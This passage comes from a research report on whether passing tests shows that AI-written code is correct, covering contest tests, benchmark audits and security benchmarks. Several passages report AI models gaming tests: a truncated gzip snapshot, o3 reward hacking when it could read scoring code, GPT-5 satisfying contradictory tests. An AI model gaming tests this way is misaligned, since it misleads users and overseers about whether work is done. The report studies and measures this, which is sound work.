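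Substitute tests also produce false fails. Wang and colleagues wrote validators for CodeContests and found that only 67.1% of its 1.18 million generated tests were legal inputs. The dataset also had no checkers for problems with several right answers. They ran its tests on real submissions to 10,166 problems, and for more than 4,000 of these the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. Counting only the wrong programs that tests catch would miss this flaw, since tests that reject everything catch every wrong program. Their replacement, CodeContests+, roughly doubled the number of problems whose tests accept at least 90% of correct programs and reject at least 90% of wrong ones.

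Shi and colleagues later tested CodeContests+ with their system, CodeHacker, which looked for programs that passed the dataset's tests but failed the official ones, and built an input to break each. On 2,000 problems, this raised the share of wrong programs caught from about 85% to 96%, so *f*, the share of wrong attempts that pass, fell from about 15% to 4%. Re-grading AI models with the new tests lowered their scores by 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points. The comparison between models changed little, although GPT-5-Mini overtook Gemini 3.0 Flash, going from 0.2 points behind to 0.2 points ahead.

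These three dataset studies treat the official verdict as the truth, so they show how far substitute tests fall short of contest tests but can't detect faults that contest tests also miss. Readers of AI results therefore need to know which tests produced a score, and a benchmark's description may not make this clear. The LiveCodeBench Pro paper praises Codeforces' hacks and expert testers, but jonathanpgabor found that the benchmark's public test set contains different tests from those on Codeforces, and that they let some incorrect solutions pass.

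### AI systems at the IOI and the ICPC

Live contests avoid this uncertainty, because the organisers' own tests judge the programs. The problems are also new and have no published solutions, so models can't rely on memorised answers such as the Django username patch that Gemini 3 Flash recited. Xu and colleagues found that models solved fewer of the more recent hard contest problems on UOJ, which suggests that the models had partly memorised solutions to older ones.

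By 2025, AI systems had reached gold-medal level in both of the best-known contests. Xu and colleagues cite such results for OpenAI's o3 on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main contest for school students, and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the 2025 ICPC world finals. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that a specialised version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Ultra model scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems. The best human contestant scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. The system worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants.

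An earlier experiment by Ginsburg on the 2025 IOI problems shows how training and repeated attempts contribute to such scores. Further training on contest problems raised a smaller Nemotron model's score from 130 points to 291. The model reached 468, above that year's gold line of 438.3, with a method called GenCorrect, which generates many different solutions, evaluates them and refines them in repeated rounds. Selection from many attempts is less of a concern at the 2026 IOI, where solutions were scored on the official tests and the system had no more chances to submit than a human did.

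False passes are a poor explanation for a result like this. If IOI tests accept wrong programs about as often as AtCoder's did, false passes could account for very little of a 174-point lead over the gold line, and human contestants would benefit from them too. The score is strong evidence that the system can solve new, fully specified problems within a time limit. The section on what passing tests shows about skill discusses whether that ability carries over to professional work.

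### What contests leave out

The features that make contest tests so informative also exclude much of the work programmers do elsewhere. Setters discard problems they can't specify or test, so contestants never have to find out what a customer wants or choose between conflicting wishes. They also seldom have to understand existing code. The wrong programs in *TrickyBugs* average 41.5 lines, about a ten-thousandth of the length of the average project in SWE-bench.

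The validator guarantees that a contestant's program will never receive an input outside the stated limits, even from a hacker. If a contest set the username problem, the statement would either mention line breaks or exclude them. A public website's only validator is the one its own programmers write, and the fault in Django's username check was in that code.

Contests also give no credit for code that people can understand or change. With coins worth 1, 3 and 4, the smallest number of coins turns out to be *N* divided by 4, rounded up, for every amount except 2. A contestant who notices this can submit one line:

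```python
print(2 if n == 2 else (n + 3) // 4)
```

The one-line program is correct for all 100,000 amounts and faster than the other programs, so it deserves full marks. But if the shop introduces a coin worth 5, the line becomes useless, and nothing in it helps the next programmer write a replacement. The program that stores its answers needs only one more number in its list of coins.

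## Wrong programs that pass

Premise 1, that a program which passes also behaves as intended on other inputs, is much harder to defend for repairs to production software than for contest problems. A contest problem has a complete statement and a guarantee about its inputs, whereas a repair usually starts from a few paragraphs by a user who has met one symptom, and its tests come from a developer who wanted to check one particular patch. Since 2024, several groups have rechecked thousands of AI-written patches that passed such tests and found that between 8% and 54% were wrong, depending on the benchmark and the method. Part of that spread comes from disagreement about what counts as wrong.

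### Missed cases, ambiguous requests and gamed tests

A false pass is a program that passes every test in the suite but violates at least one requirement of the task. Differing from the reference solution doesn't by itself make a program a false pass. The definition assumes that someone can say what the task requires. Yao and colleagues give three examples from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks in which both the tasks and the tests were written from scratch.

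In one of them, the tests missed a required case. The task was to let users of a small programming language assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. One submission copied the values across one at a time, roughly like this Python function:

```python
def assign_reversed(a, values):
    for i in range(len(a)):
        a[len(a) - 1 - i] = values[i]
```

This works if `a` and `values` are separate lists, as they were in all the official tests. But a user may also want to reverse a list by assigning it to itself. The loop then overwrites elements it still has to read, and `[10, 20, 30]` becomes `[10, 20, 10]`.

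In another case, the task description was ambiguous. The task was to let a line-counting tool write its results to a file, which the user names after a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The reference solution splits the text only at the first colon, so it handles file names that contain colons, but many submissions don't. The description doesn't mention such names, and no official test includes one. Whether these submissions are false passes depends on whether a careful reader should have thought of the case. Yao and colleagues blamed the description and pointed out that one more sentence would have made the requirement clear.

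In the remaining example, the author gamed the tests. The task involved compressed snapshots of running programs, and a test checked that one snapshot was smaller than another. The submission compressed its data with gzip, a common compression format, then cut off the end if the result was too long. The truncated file was no longer valid gzip, so nobody could restore a snapshot from it. A test that decompressed the file would have caught this.

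Gaming the tests also requires a gap in them, so it overlaps with the missed case. But the list function, which misses a case, still does nearly everything the task requires, while the shortened snapshot, the result of gaming, is useless.

It can be hard to tell whether a model gamed a test or misunderstood the task. A task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, concerned readers' notes that conflict when two book records merge. The program had to keep both notes and report the number of failures. The official test contained only one conflict, so it did not reveal that GPT-5.6's submission reported one failure however many there were. The submission also abandoned the whole update, including notes that could have been moved safely. Yao and colleagues present this as gaming, but they concede that the task description uses the phrase "one failure", and they make no claim about what the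 model intended or knew.

### What program repair found in the 2010s

Researchers encountered false passes well before language models could write patches. Automatic repair systems such as GenProg took a program with a failing test, generated many small changes to its code, and kept a change that made all the tests pass. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches that three such systems had reported. The overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most didn't even pass the tests, but were counted as passing because of errors in the evaluation software.

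Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. They found that it produced at least as many test-passing patches as the three earlier systems. Removing a feature that crashes often makes the program pass because the crash disappears too, and the suite may have no other test of that feature.

Martinez and colleagues read 84 test-passing patches for Java programs and judged only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues found that a second test suite, withheld from the repair system, helped to expose incorrect patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) summarises both results.

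These rates don't carry over to modern coding agents. The old systems searched for any change that passed tests they could run, whereas SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent. Hiding the tests removes one cause of false passes, but wrong programs can still pass where the tests have gaps.

### Reading patches by hand

The most direct audit is to have people read the patches. For *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) took 251 patches that a GPT-4-based agent had written and that had passed all the tests in the original SWE-bench. Three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the developers' own.

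| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect fix | 32 |
| Incomplete fix | 37 |
| Changed different files or functions from the developers | 9 |
| Solution already given in the issue or its comments | 82 |
| Correct | 91 |

They attribute the first three groups, 31% of the patches, to weak tests. Their best-known result, a fall in the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, also counts the 82 leaked solutions as failures. But a copied patch can be correct, like the username patch that Gemini 3 Flash recited. Counting only the 78 patches with weak tests as failures lowers the score to about 9%.

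Readers can wrongly reject good code, because they have to work out in their heads what effect a difference from the developers' patch has. A fix that changes a different file, for example, isn't necessarily wrong. One of the study's examples of an incorrect fix looks doubtful. The task was to make Django's ordered set, a collection that remembers the order of its members, reversible. According to the study, the developers' patch reverses a whole dictionary, while the agent's reverses only its keys and so gives different output. But in Python, reversing a dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, and Django's ordered set stores its members as keys. Two functions that fit the study's description would therefore return the same members in the same order.

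Readers can also overlook faults that a single run would reveal, and they have to start again with every new agent.

### Comparing behaviour with the developers' patch

SWE-bench Verified runs only the test files that the developers changed in their own patch. Wang, Pradel and Liu collected the 877 passing patches from three agents on this benchmark and first ran the projects' other existing tests on them, leaving out those that check coding style. They found that 7.8% of the patches had broken something that worked before.

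The researchers then had a language model write tests that gave different results on the agent's patch and the developers' patch, and ran each test 20 times per patch to discard unstable ones. This method, called PatchDiff, found a difference for 29.6% of the patches. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy failed to create a point in the plane because it wrongly detected imaginary coordinates. The developers corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent disabled the check in the situation the user had reported, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Kali's patches worked in much the same way.

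A difference in behaviour isn't necessarily a fault, though. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because it was unclear from the issues which behaviour was wanted. One issue was about saving a figure from the plotting library Matplotlib to a file. When the file was reloaded, the figure kept its link to the drawing area with the developers' patch but lost it with the agent's, and nothing in the issue required either result.

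From this sample they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which in effect counts every undecided patch as correct. If every undecided patch were wrong, the estimate would be about 31%. The method also depends on the language model finding an input that makes the two patches behave differently, and it can't detect a fault that both patches share.

### Strengthening the tests in advance

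An alternative is to improve each task's tests once and then rerun every patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write more tests and reviewed by hand each case where a passing patch and the developers' patch gave different results. One task asked for a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn to handle missing data. The original test had missing values in both coordinates. One agent's passing patch removed the missing values from each coordinate separately and stopped with an error if the two lists then had different lengths, so it failed whenever only one coordinate had missing values.

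Researchers found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 92 of the 584 passing patches for those tasks were wrong. They also found that the benchmark's software misread test logs. If a test printed its description on a separate line, the software could record the description as the test's name and fail to link the result to the test. Correcting this exposed 79 more wrong patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had recorded as passing.

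In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched harder for wrong programs that pass. They had GPT-5 write tests for each task, including tests for any relevant lines of code that the suite hadn't yet run. The model then wrote deliberately flawed patches, and whenever one passed, it added a test to reject that patch. Expert testers on Codeforces strengthen contest tests in a similar way.

Of 11,041 passing patches from the 30 top-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. In a manual classification of 100 of the rejected patches, 47 were logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

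On the same 11,041 patches, UTBoost's tests rejected only 105. A low count of false passes may therefore mean only that the auditors' tests were weak too. Even with the stronger method, test writers work before seeing any submissions, so they have to guess what mistakes programmers will make. When Yao and colleagues applied it to three newer benchmarks, it caught only a tenth of the false passes they had found by examining each submission.

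### Auditing each attempt

That examination is the main part of TestJack, the auditing tool by Yao and colleagues. An AI agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and checks the submission for signs that it violates any of them. For each suspected fault, the agent looks for a test that the reference solution passes and the submission fails. A second agent then checks the test against the description alone and discards any test that requires something the description doesn't.

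In a submission for the music server Navidrome, the agent found that the new code stored image locations in a database column that didn't exist. The task description explicitly required this column. The benchmark graded the task with a single test, which covered only how the program scans folders. Navidrome's existing database tests failed on the submission, but the benchmark didn't run them.

Yao and colleagues showed that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts by recent models across five benchmarks were wrong. This lowered the share of attempts counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The last column of the table breaks down by benchmark the earlier estimate that about 26% of wrong attempts pass. Like that estimate, the breakdown assumes that the audit caught every wrong attempt that passed and that every failed attempt was actually wrong.

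| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share of passing attempts refuted | Share of wrong attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |

In all five benchmarks, about a quarter of the wrong attempts passed (last column), which suggests that the tests in SWE-bench Verified are not far better than those in DeepSWE. SWE-bench Verified has a much lower refuted share mainly because the models get most of its tasks right, so few of the passes are false. An old benchmark can therefore look trustworthy just because its tasks have become easy.

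The overall figure of 34.4% depends heavily on DeepSWE, which supplied 1,240 of the 1,545 refuted attempts. Without it, the figure would be 18.6%.

Like PatchDiff, TestJack can't confirm a fault that the reference solution shares. It could also reject a correct program if both agents infer a requirement that the description doesn't contain. Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few submissions per task and reusing the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, this rejected 1,863 attempts, but the full audit rejected only about half of those. They attribute the disagreement mainly to ambiguous descriptions, which they found in 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks.

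### Do the stronger tests ask for too much?

An agent's developers could object that many of these "wrong" patches did everything the issue asked, and that the auditors added requirements of their own. This objection applies most to SWE-ABS, because its tests start from the patch written by the project's developers. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details of that patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving those 53 tasks out lowers the figure to 15.2%.

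One of the main examples is debatable. The issue asked for a different way of passing a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The added test supplied a password that wasn't text, such as a whole number, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert it to text. It's fair to call the missing conversion a careless omission, but also fair to call the test unreasonable.

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) used written rules to review 60 Django patches that SWE-ABS rejects. They reclassified 8 as correct, 7 of them because the test required an implementation detail such as the name of a helper function. An AI model then judged whether the issue required what the failing test checked. For the remaining 52 patches, it answered yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14.

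The issue clearly required the tested behaviour for 6 of the original 60 patches, and may have required it for as many as 20. If these patches were typical, the SWE-ABS figure of a fifth would fall to between 2% and 7%. This is a rough estimate from one project and one AI judge. It also uses a narrow standard, since issues seldom mention that existing features should keep working. The stronger tests were also too lenient, because 3 of 30 patches that passed them were wrong.

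The objection is weaker against the other audits. The 7.8% of patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu caught with existing tests broke behaviour that the projects' developers had chosen to protect. Yao and colleagues accepted only tests that they could tie to the task description, and showed that 7.6% of passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified were wrong. The two studies used different agents and methods, so their agreement may be partly luck, but about 8% is a reasonable minimum for the share of passing patches on that benchmark that are wrong. The 20% figure is better read as the share of patches that differ from the developers' in ways that might matter.

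### Good programs that fail

The original tests can also be too strict, which was one of OpenAI's two reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress. It selected the 138 tasks that the model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six software engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

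- **Tests that insist on one implementation** affected 35.5% of the reviewed tasks. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions this name, so a working solution that calls its function something else fails before any test of its behaviour begins.
- **Tests of things that nobody requested** affected 18.8%. In a SymPy task, the developers' patch had resolved three separate issues and came with tests for all three. The task description covers only one of them.

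The remaining 5.1% had other problems. Since OpenAI chose tasks that a model had failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the 500 are unfair.

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers in training, and unfair tests make this problem worse. To pass one Django task, a program must add a new option called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced an option of that name around version 4.1, and its solution added the option. A programmer working only from the description would probably have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

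The top score of 97% leaves about 15 tasks unsolved. Even if all 15 were among the 82 flawed ones, the leading model must have passed at least 67 tasks whose tests OpenAI's reviewers thought unfair. It may have passed some by guessing well from a project's naming habits, but it likely passed many from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

If the tests fail some correct attempts, the estimate that a quarter of wrong attempts pass is too low. Yao and colleagues recorded 195 failed attempts on SWE-bench Verified. If half of those were correct, the tests would have passed 38% of the wrong attempts, not 24%.

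OpenAI at first recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks in several programming languages. Within eight months, the best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited it too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Engineers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, and an AI-assisted review found 200. The flaws included tests that were too strict or too weak. For 9.4% of all the tasks, weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem, more than twice the share in the AI-assisted review.

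Sometimes a correct program fails even though nothing is wrong with the tests. In *Decided or Open?*, Nafis (2026) searched archived results for AI-written repairs to Java programs and found patches that exactly copied the developers' own fix, all of which should have passed. On bugs where both GPT-4 and a model called RepairLLaMA had produced such copies, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. The fault lay in the software that ran the tests. An error that affects one model thirteen times as often as another can easily reverse a comparison between them.

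### How often models game tests

How often a model games tests depends a great deal on what it can see. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks where it could read the scoring code, and less than 1% of runs on a broader set of software tasks.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing tasks so that they contradicted the task descriptions. A program that follows the description then fails, so every pass means the model violated the description to satisfy the tests. In one version of the experiment, GPT-5 passed about three-quarters of the SWE-bench tasks. The rate dropped to nearly zero when the tests were hidden. Because such tasks cannot be passed honestly, the result is a poor guide to ordinary work, but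 it does show that a capable model will often satisfy the tests instead of following the description when the two conflict.

Gaming still occurs in 2026, as the shortened gzip file shows, but Yao and colleagues don't report how many of their 1,545 refuted attempts involved it, so that total isn't a rate of gaming. Ordinary mistakes probably account for most false passes on hidden tests, since logic errors and incomplete fixes made up 82 of the 100 patches that Yu, Cao and colleagues sorted by hand. The balance may differ where models can read the tests or learn from repeated results, as they do when developers train them with test results as a reward.

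## Security, which depends on inputs nobody thought to test

Security strains premise 1 more than any other requirement. A functional test shows that a program gives the right result for some inputs. A security claim is that *no* input makes the program do something forbidden, such as reveal another user's files, even if an attacker has spent weeks looking for one.

The failure-rate formula doesn't help here, because attackers don't pick inputs at random. If one filename in a billion makes a program leak a secret, ordinary users may never type it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. An attacker on a public website can also send any input, unlike a hacker on Codeforces.

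### A download function that leaves its folder

The Python function below returns a file from the folder `/srv/files`, or `None` if no such file exists.

```python
import os

FOLDER = "/srv/files"

def download(name):
    path = os.path.join(FOLDER, name)
    if not os.path.isfile(path):
        return None
    with open(path, "rb") as file:
        return file.read()

def test_file():
    assert download("menu.txt") == b"Soup"

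def test_subfolder():
    assert download("2026/may.txt") == b"Salad"

def test_missing_file():
    assert download("nothing.txt") is None
```

With the two sample files in place, all three tests pass, and together they run every line of the function. But in a file path, `..` means "the folder above". A request for `../secret.txt` therefore opens `/srv/secret.txt`, and on a Linux server `../../etc/passwd` returns the list of user accounts. Security specialists call this attack path traversal. A single test exposes it:

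```python
def test_stays_in_folder():
    # /srv/secret.txt exists and must stay private
    assert download("../secret.txt") is None
```

Whoever writes this test must already have the attack in mind. Ordinary users have no reason to type a name that starts with `..`, so the test's author won't find one among normal requests. The author must also put a file at `/srv/secret.txt` first. Otherwise the function returns `None` because there is nothing to read, and the faulty program passes. Someone who knows this much about the attack would probably have written the function differently.

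A programmer who sees the new test fail might reject every name that contains `..`. All four tests then pass, but `download("/srv/secret.txt")` still returns the secret, because `os.path.join` ignores the folder when the name starts with a slash. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, test for path traversal with plain names, absolute paths like `/srv/secret.txt`, names with backslashes, and names in two encoded forms that a web server may decode back into `..`.

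A better repair works out where the path really leads before opening anything:

```python
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(FOLDER, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([FOLDER, path]) != FOLDER:
        return None
```

The function now refuses every path that leads outside the folder, as long as `/srv/files` isn't itself a link and nobody can swap files between the check and the opening of the file. A reader can establish this for all names at once by reasoning about the code, as Dijkstra recommended.

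### Testing the same code for function and for security

Since 2025, several groups have run functional tests and security tests on the same AI-written programs. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asked language models to write web backends, the parts of web applications that run on the server. Its 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. For each scenario, security experts wrote functional tests and exploits, which are requests that try to make the program do something forbidden. In the published version, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

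A successful exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a program that withstands one exploit may still be vulnerable to others. Each BaxBench scenario has only one to four security tests, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026). In *AutoBaxBuilder*, Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write new exploits for the same scenarios, and these marked more than twice as many programs insecure as the original tests had. In these studies, "secure" therefore means only that a program withstood the attacks the researchers tried.

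Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes benchmark from vulnerabilities that real Python projects had repaired. For each one, they took the version before the repair and deleted the code for the affected feature. A coding agent then had to rewrite the feature from a description that didn't mention the vulnerability. The functional tests came from the old version and the security tests from the repair, so the original human code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests. The agent with the best functional score, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, passed the functional tests on 57% of the 186 tasks but passed both sets of tests on only 11.8%.

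One of its failures was in Django's function for checking passwords. For accounts with no usable password, the agent's code correctly refused the login, but did so immediately. Django runs a slow dummy check in such cases so that all refusals take about the same time. Without that check, an attacker can time the refusals to find out which usernames exist. A test that checks only the function's return value can't detect this.

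The largest recent successor is LSCBench, introduced in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). It turns 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages into 450 tasks that require an agent to fill in a function, write a whole file or rebuild a larger part of a project. Five of the six agents tested produced working code for about 90% of the tasks. The most secure agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that worked and was secure for 25.1% of them.

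In one LSCBench task, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports archives of YAML files (YAML is a text format for structured data). It wrote 33 checks, fixed a fault they revealed, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it had used the YAML library's default settings, which let an attacker upload a file that creates Java objects of their choosing. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe mode and passed the security tests.

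The gap between working and secure code varies greatly with the tasks. The table adds two results. Endor Labs, a security company, ranks newer agents on the SusVibes tasks in its *Agent Security League*. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports how the coding agent Claude Code did on 48 other tasks. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Tasks | Model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code found insecure |
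|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tasks in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94% | 87% | 8% |
| BaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 83% | 36% | 57% |
| LSCBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 25% | 72% |
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 12% | 79% |
| SusVibes, run by Endor Labs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 8% | 91% |

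The high figures near the bottom show that a high functional score is very weak evidence of security on tasks like the ones tested. They don't show that most AI-written code is insecure, because SusVibes and LSCBench contain only tasks on which somebody had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured the harder ones. They also don't show that people do better, since the original code for every SusVibes task would score zero for security.

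### Security reminders and newer models

Asking for secure code can help. Wu and colleagues reran four models with an extra sentence asking for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its share of working solutions fell by only 1.5 percentage points. Two other models gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The extra sentence doesn't describe any particular flaw, so the models that improved must already have been able to avoid many of them. Even with that sentence, every model failed to produce working, secure code for more than half of the tasks.

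Other experiments found smaller gains. When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task, the share of its programs that were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%, and the share that worked fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. Most users could expect an even smaller gain, because they wouldn't know which weakness to name. On the 48 tasks, asking for security made Claude Code's programs more secure but broke more of them, so the share that both worked and were secure rose by just over one percentage point.

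Sun and colleagues found more direct evidence that agents fail to use what they know. They removed code that had once contained a memory fault from C and C++ projects, and asked agents to write it again. In one version of each project, similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check, and in the other it didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the fault in 91% of attempts when the similar code was safe, but in only 42% when it wasn't. When three other agents were asked to review their own faulty code just after writing it, they identified the vulnerability 70% of the time on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, hadn't warned of it in any of its final messages.

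Newer models write more secure code, at least on small tasks. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, tested 32 models from seven families on 119 short programming tasks, with 100 attempts per task. In every family, the newest generation wrote more working and secure code than the oldest, but no family closed the gap between working code and secure code. Some of the newest proprietary models also made memory and arithmetic mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

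Progress on SusVibes has been much less even. The best functional score in Endor Labs' ranking was more than 20 points above the original study's, but the best security score, from GPT-5.4, was only 17.3%. Some security scores were too high at first because agents had found the projects' own fixes in leftover files or recalled them from training. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall Not Reasoning* that the gap between functional and security scores remained after Endor Labs corrected the inflated scores.

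Training aimed at security can help models write safer code. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared a more secure agent with a less secure one on tasks where both wrote working code. The less secure agent was less than half as likely to plan and test for the relevant risk. They then trained a smaller model to do both, which raised its share of secure solutions on BaxBench by 6.9 percentage points.

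### Fuzzers, static analysers and AI bug-finders

All the tests so far depend on somebody knowing the attack. Other automatic checks can find vulnerabilities that nobody has described in advance.

A *fuzzer* runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs, many of them malformed, and checks for crashes. It doesn't need a list of correct outputs, because a program shouldn't crash on any input. Fuzzing works especially well for C and C++, where a malformed input can make a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on open-source projects for this reason. But an ordinary fuzzer would miss the fault in the download function even if it tried `../secret.txt`, because the function would return a file without crashing, just as it does for `menu.txt`.

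*Static analysis* examines code without running it. A typical rule reports any user-supplied text that reaches a function such as `open` without a safety check, so it could catch the download fault regardless of which file names the tests use. It can also raise a false alarm if the check is somewhere the analyser doesn't recognise. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on secure AI-written code, notes that analysing a single file can miss defences elsewhere in the project. Static analysers also miss flaws that their rules don't cover. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an early study of code from GitHub Copilot in which the analyser CodeQL found the weakness being studied in 18% of samples, while people found it in 74%.

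AI bug-finders can read a program and devise an attack for it, combining some strengths of both methods. When von Arx and colleagues checked GPT-5's 71 security tests for BaxBench by hand, they found only one that was unsound. The coding company Cognition included security repairs among the tasks in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), and reports there that an AI audit found a vulnerability in an open-source project's own code.

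AI bug-finders still miss many vulnerabilities. GPT-5's exploits missed 164 programs that the experts' exploits caught, mostly because they didn't check whether passwords were stored unencrypted. Repairing flaws is also difficult. *SecProbe* (2026) tests whether agents can find and repair vulnerabilities, and the best agent fully succeeded in only 28% of its attempts.

Some flaws are hard for any of these methods to catch because they depend on rules that aren't in the code. Suppose a shop uses the repaired download function for its customers' invoices. A customer who requests `invoice-1042.txt` instead of `invoice-1041.txt` may receive somebody else's bill. The program doesn't crash, the path stays inside the folder, and the same code would be safe for a restaurant's menus. An AI reviewer might guess from the word "invoice" that something is wrong, but it can't tell from this function whether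 the shop's accountant should be able to see every invoice.

Attackers can also misuse a feature that works as intended. For example, a website may let users add a picture by entering its web address, which the server then visits. An attacker can enter the address of a machine that only the server can reach. In LSCBench, agents produced working and secure code in 2.4% of attempts at tasks with this type of weakness. The figure was 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold sensitive information, and 34.3% for tasks involving memory faults. The reminder to write secure code barely helped with the first two types of task.

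Wu and colleagues explain that a memory check is part of writing code well, while these other defences require thinking about how people will use and attack the finished program. The benchmark may also require knowledge that the agents couldn't have. A human programmer who was unsure which data to keep private could ask someone, but the agents couldn't. Once somebody has stated the rule, a tester can easily check it by logging in as one customer and confirming that the program refuses a request for another customer's invoice.

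## Unstated requirements and what maintainers reject

Premise 2 is that the tests cover everything the users need. In the invoice example they didn't, and no programmer could have worked out the missing rule from the code. Many other rules are easier to infer, and people who request a change expect a competent programmer to follow them without a reminder.

### Half a repair

Suppose a website has two username checks, as Django does, one for all alphabets and one for plain English letters. A user reports that `valid_username` accepts "joe" followed by a line break, and a programmer corrects its pattern and adds a test:

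```python
import re

def valid_username(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+\Z", name) is not None

def valid_ascii_username(name):
    return re.match(r"^[\w.@+-]+$", name, re.ASCII) is not None

def test_trailing_line_break():
    assert valid_username("joe\n") == False
```

The test passes, and the programmer has done exactly what the user asked. But `valid_ascii_username` still ends its pattern with `$`, so it also accepts "joe" plus a line break. A maintainer would probably send the patch back, because a programmer who understood the fault in one function should have checked for it in the function below.

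The programmer missed an unstated requirement, something that a competent contributor should infer from the request, the code or its use. In *Common Sense Knowledge, Ontology and Text Mining for Implicit Requirements*, Emebo, Varde and Daramola (2021) define a similar concept, the implicit requirement, as a need that people assume a system will meet, although nobody raised it while the team was collecting requirements.

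*HiddenLens* (2026) distinguishes unstated requirements from flaws in the wording of a request. A request is ambiguous if it has several conflicting readings, and vague if it is too imprecise. A careful reader can see either problem in the text, but nothing in the text shows that a requirement is missing. Preferences are a third category, in which either choice would serve the project equally well.

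| | Example | What a competent contributor does |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated requirement** | `valid_username` must refuse a trailing line break | Repairs it |
| **Unstated requirement** | `valid_ascii_username` must refuse it too | Repairs both |
| **Ambiguous request** | "Usernames mustn't end in a line break" could mean refusing such names or deleting the line break | Asks, or picks one and mentions the choice |
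| **Preference** | The pattern can start with `^` or `\A`, which behave identically here | Uses either |

These boundaries can move, for example when a project adopts a style rule and turns a preference into a requirement. People also disagree about how much a contributor should infer. Yao and colleagues count a requirement as implicit only if it follows from the task description together with the project's documented behaviour. A maintainer may expect contributors to infer more, since they can also read the code.

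### Benchmarks that leave unstated requirements out

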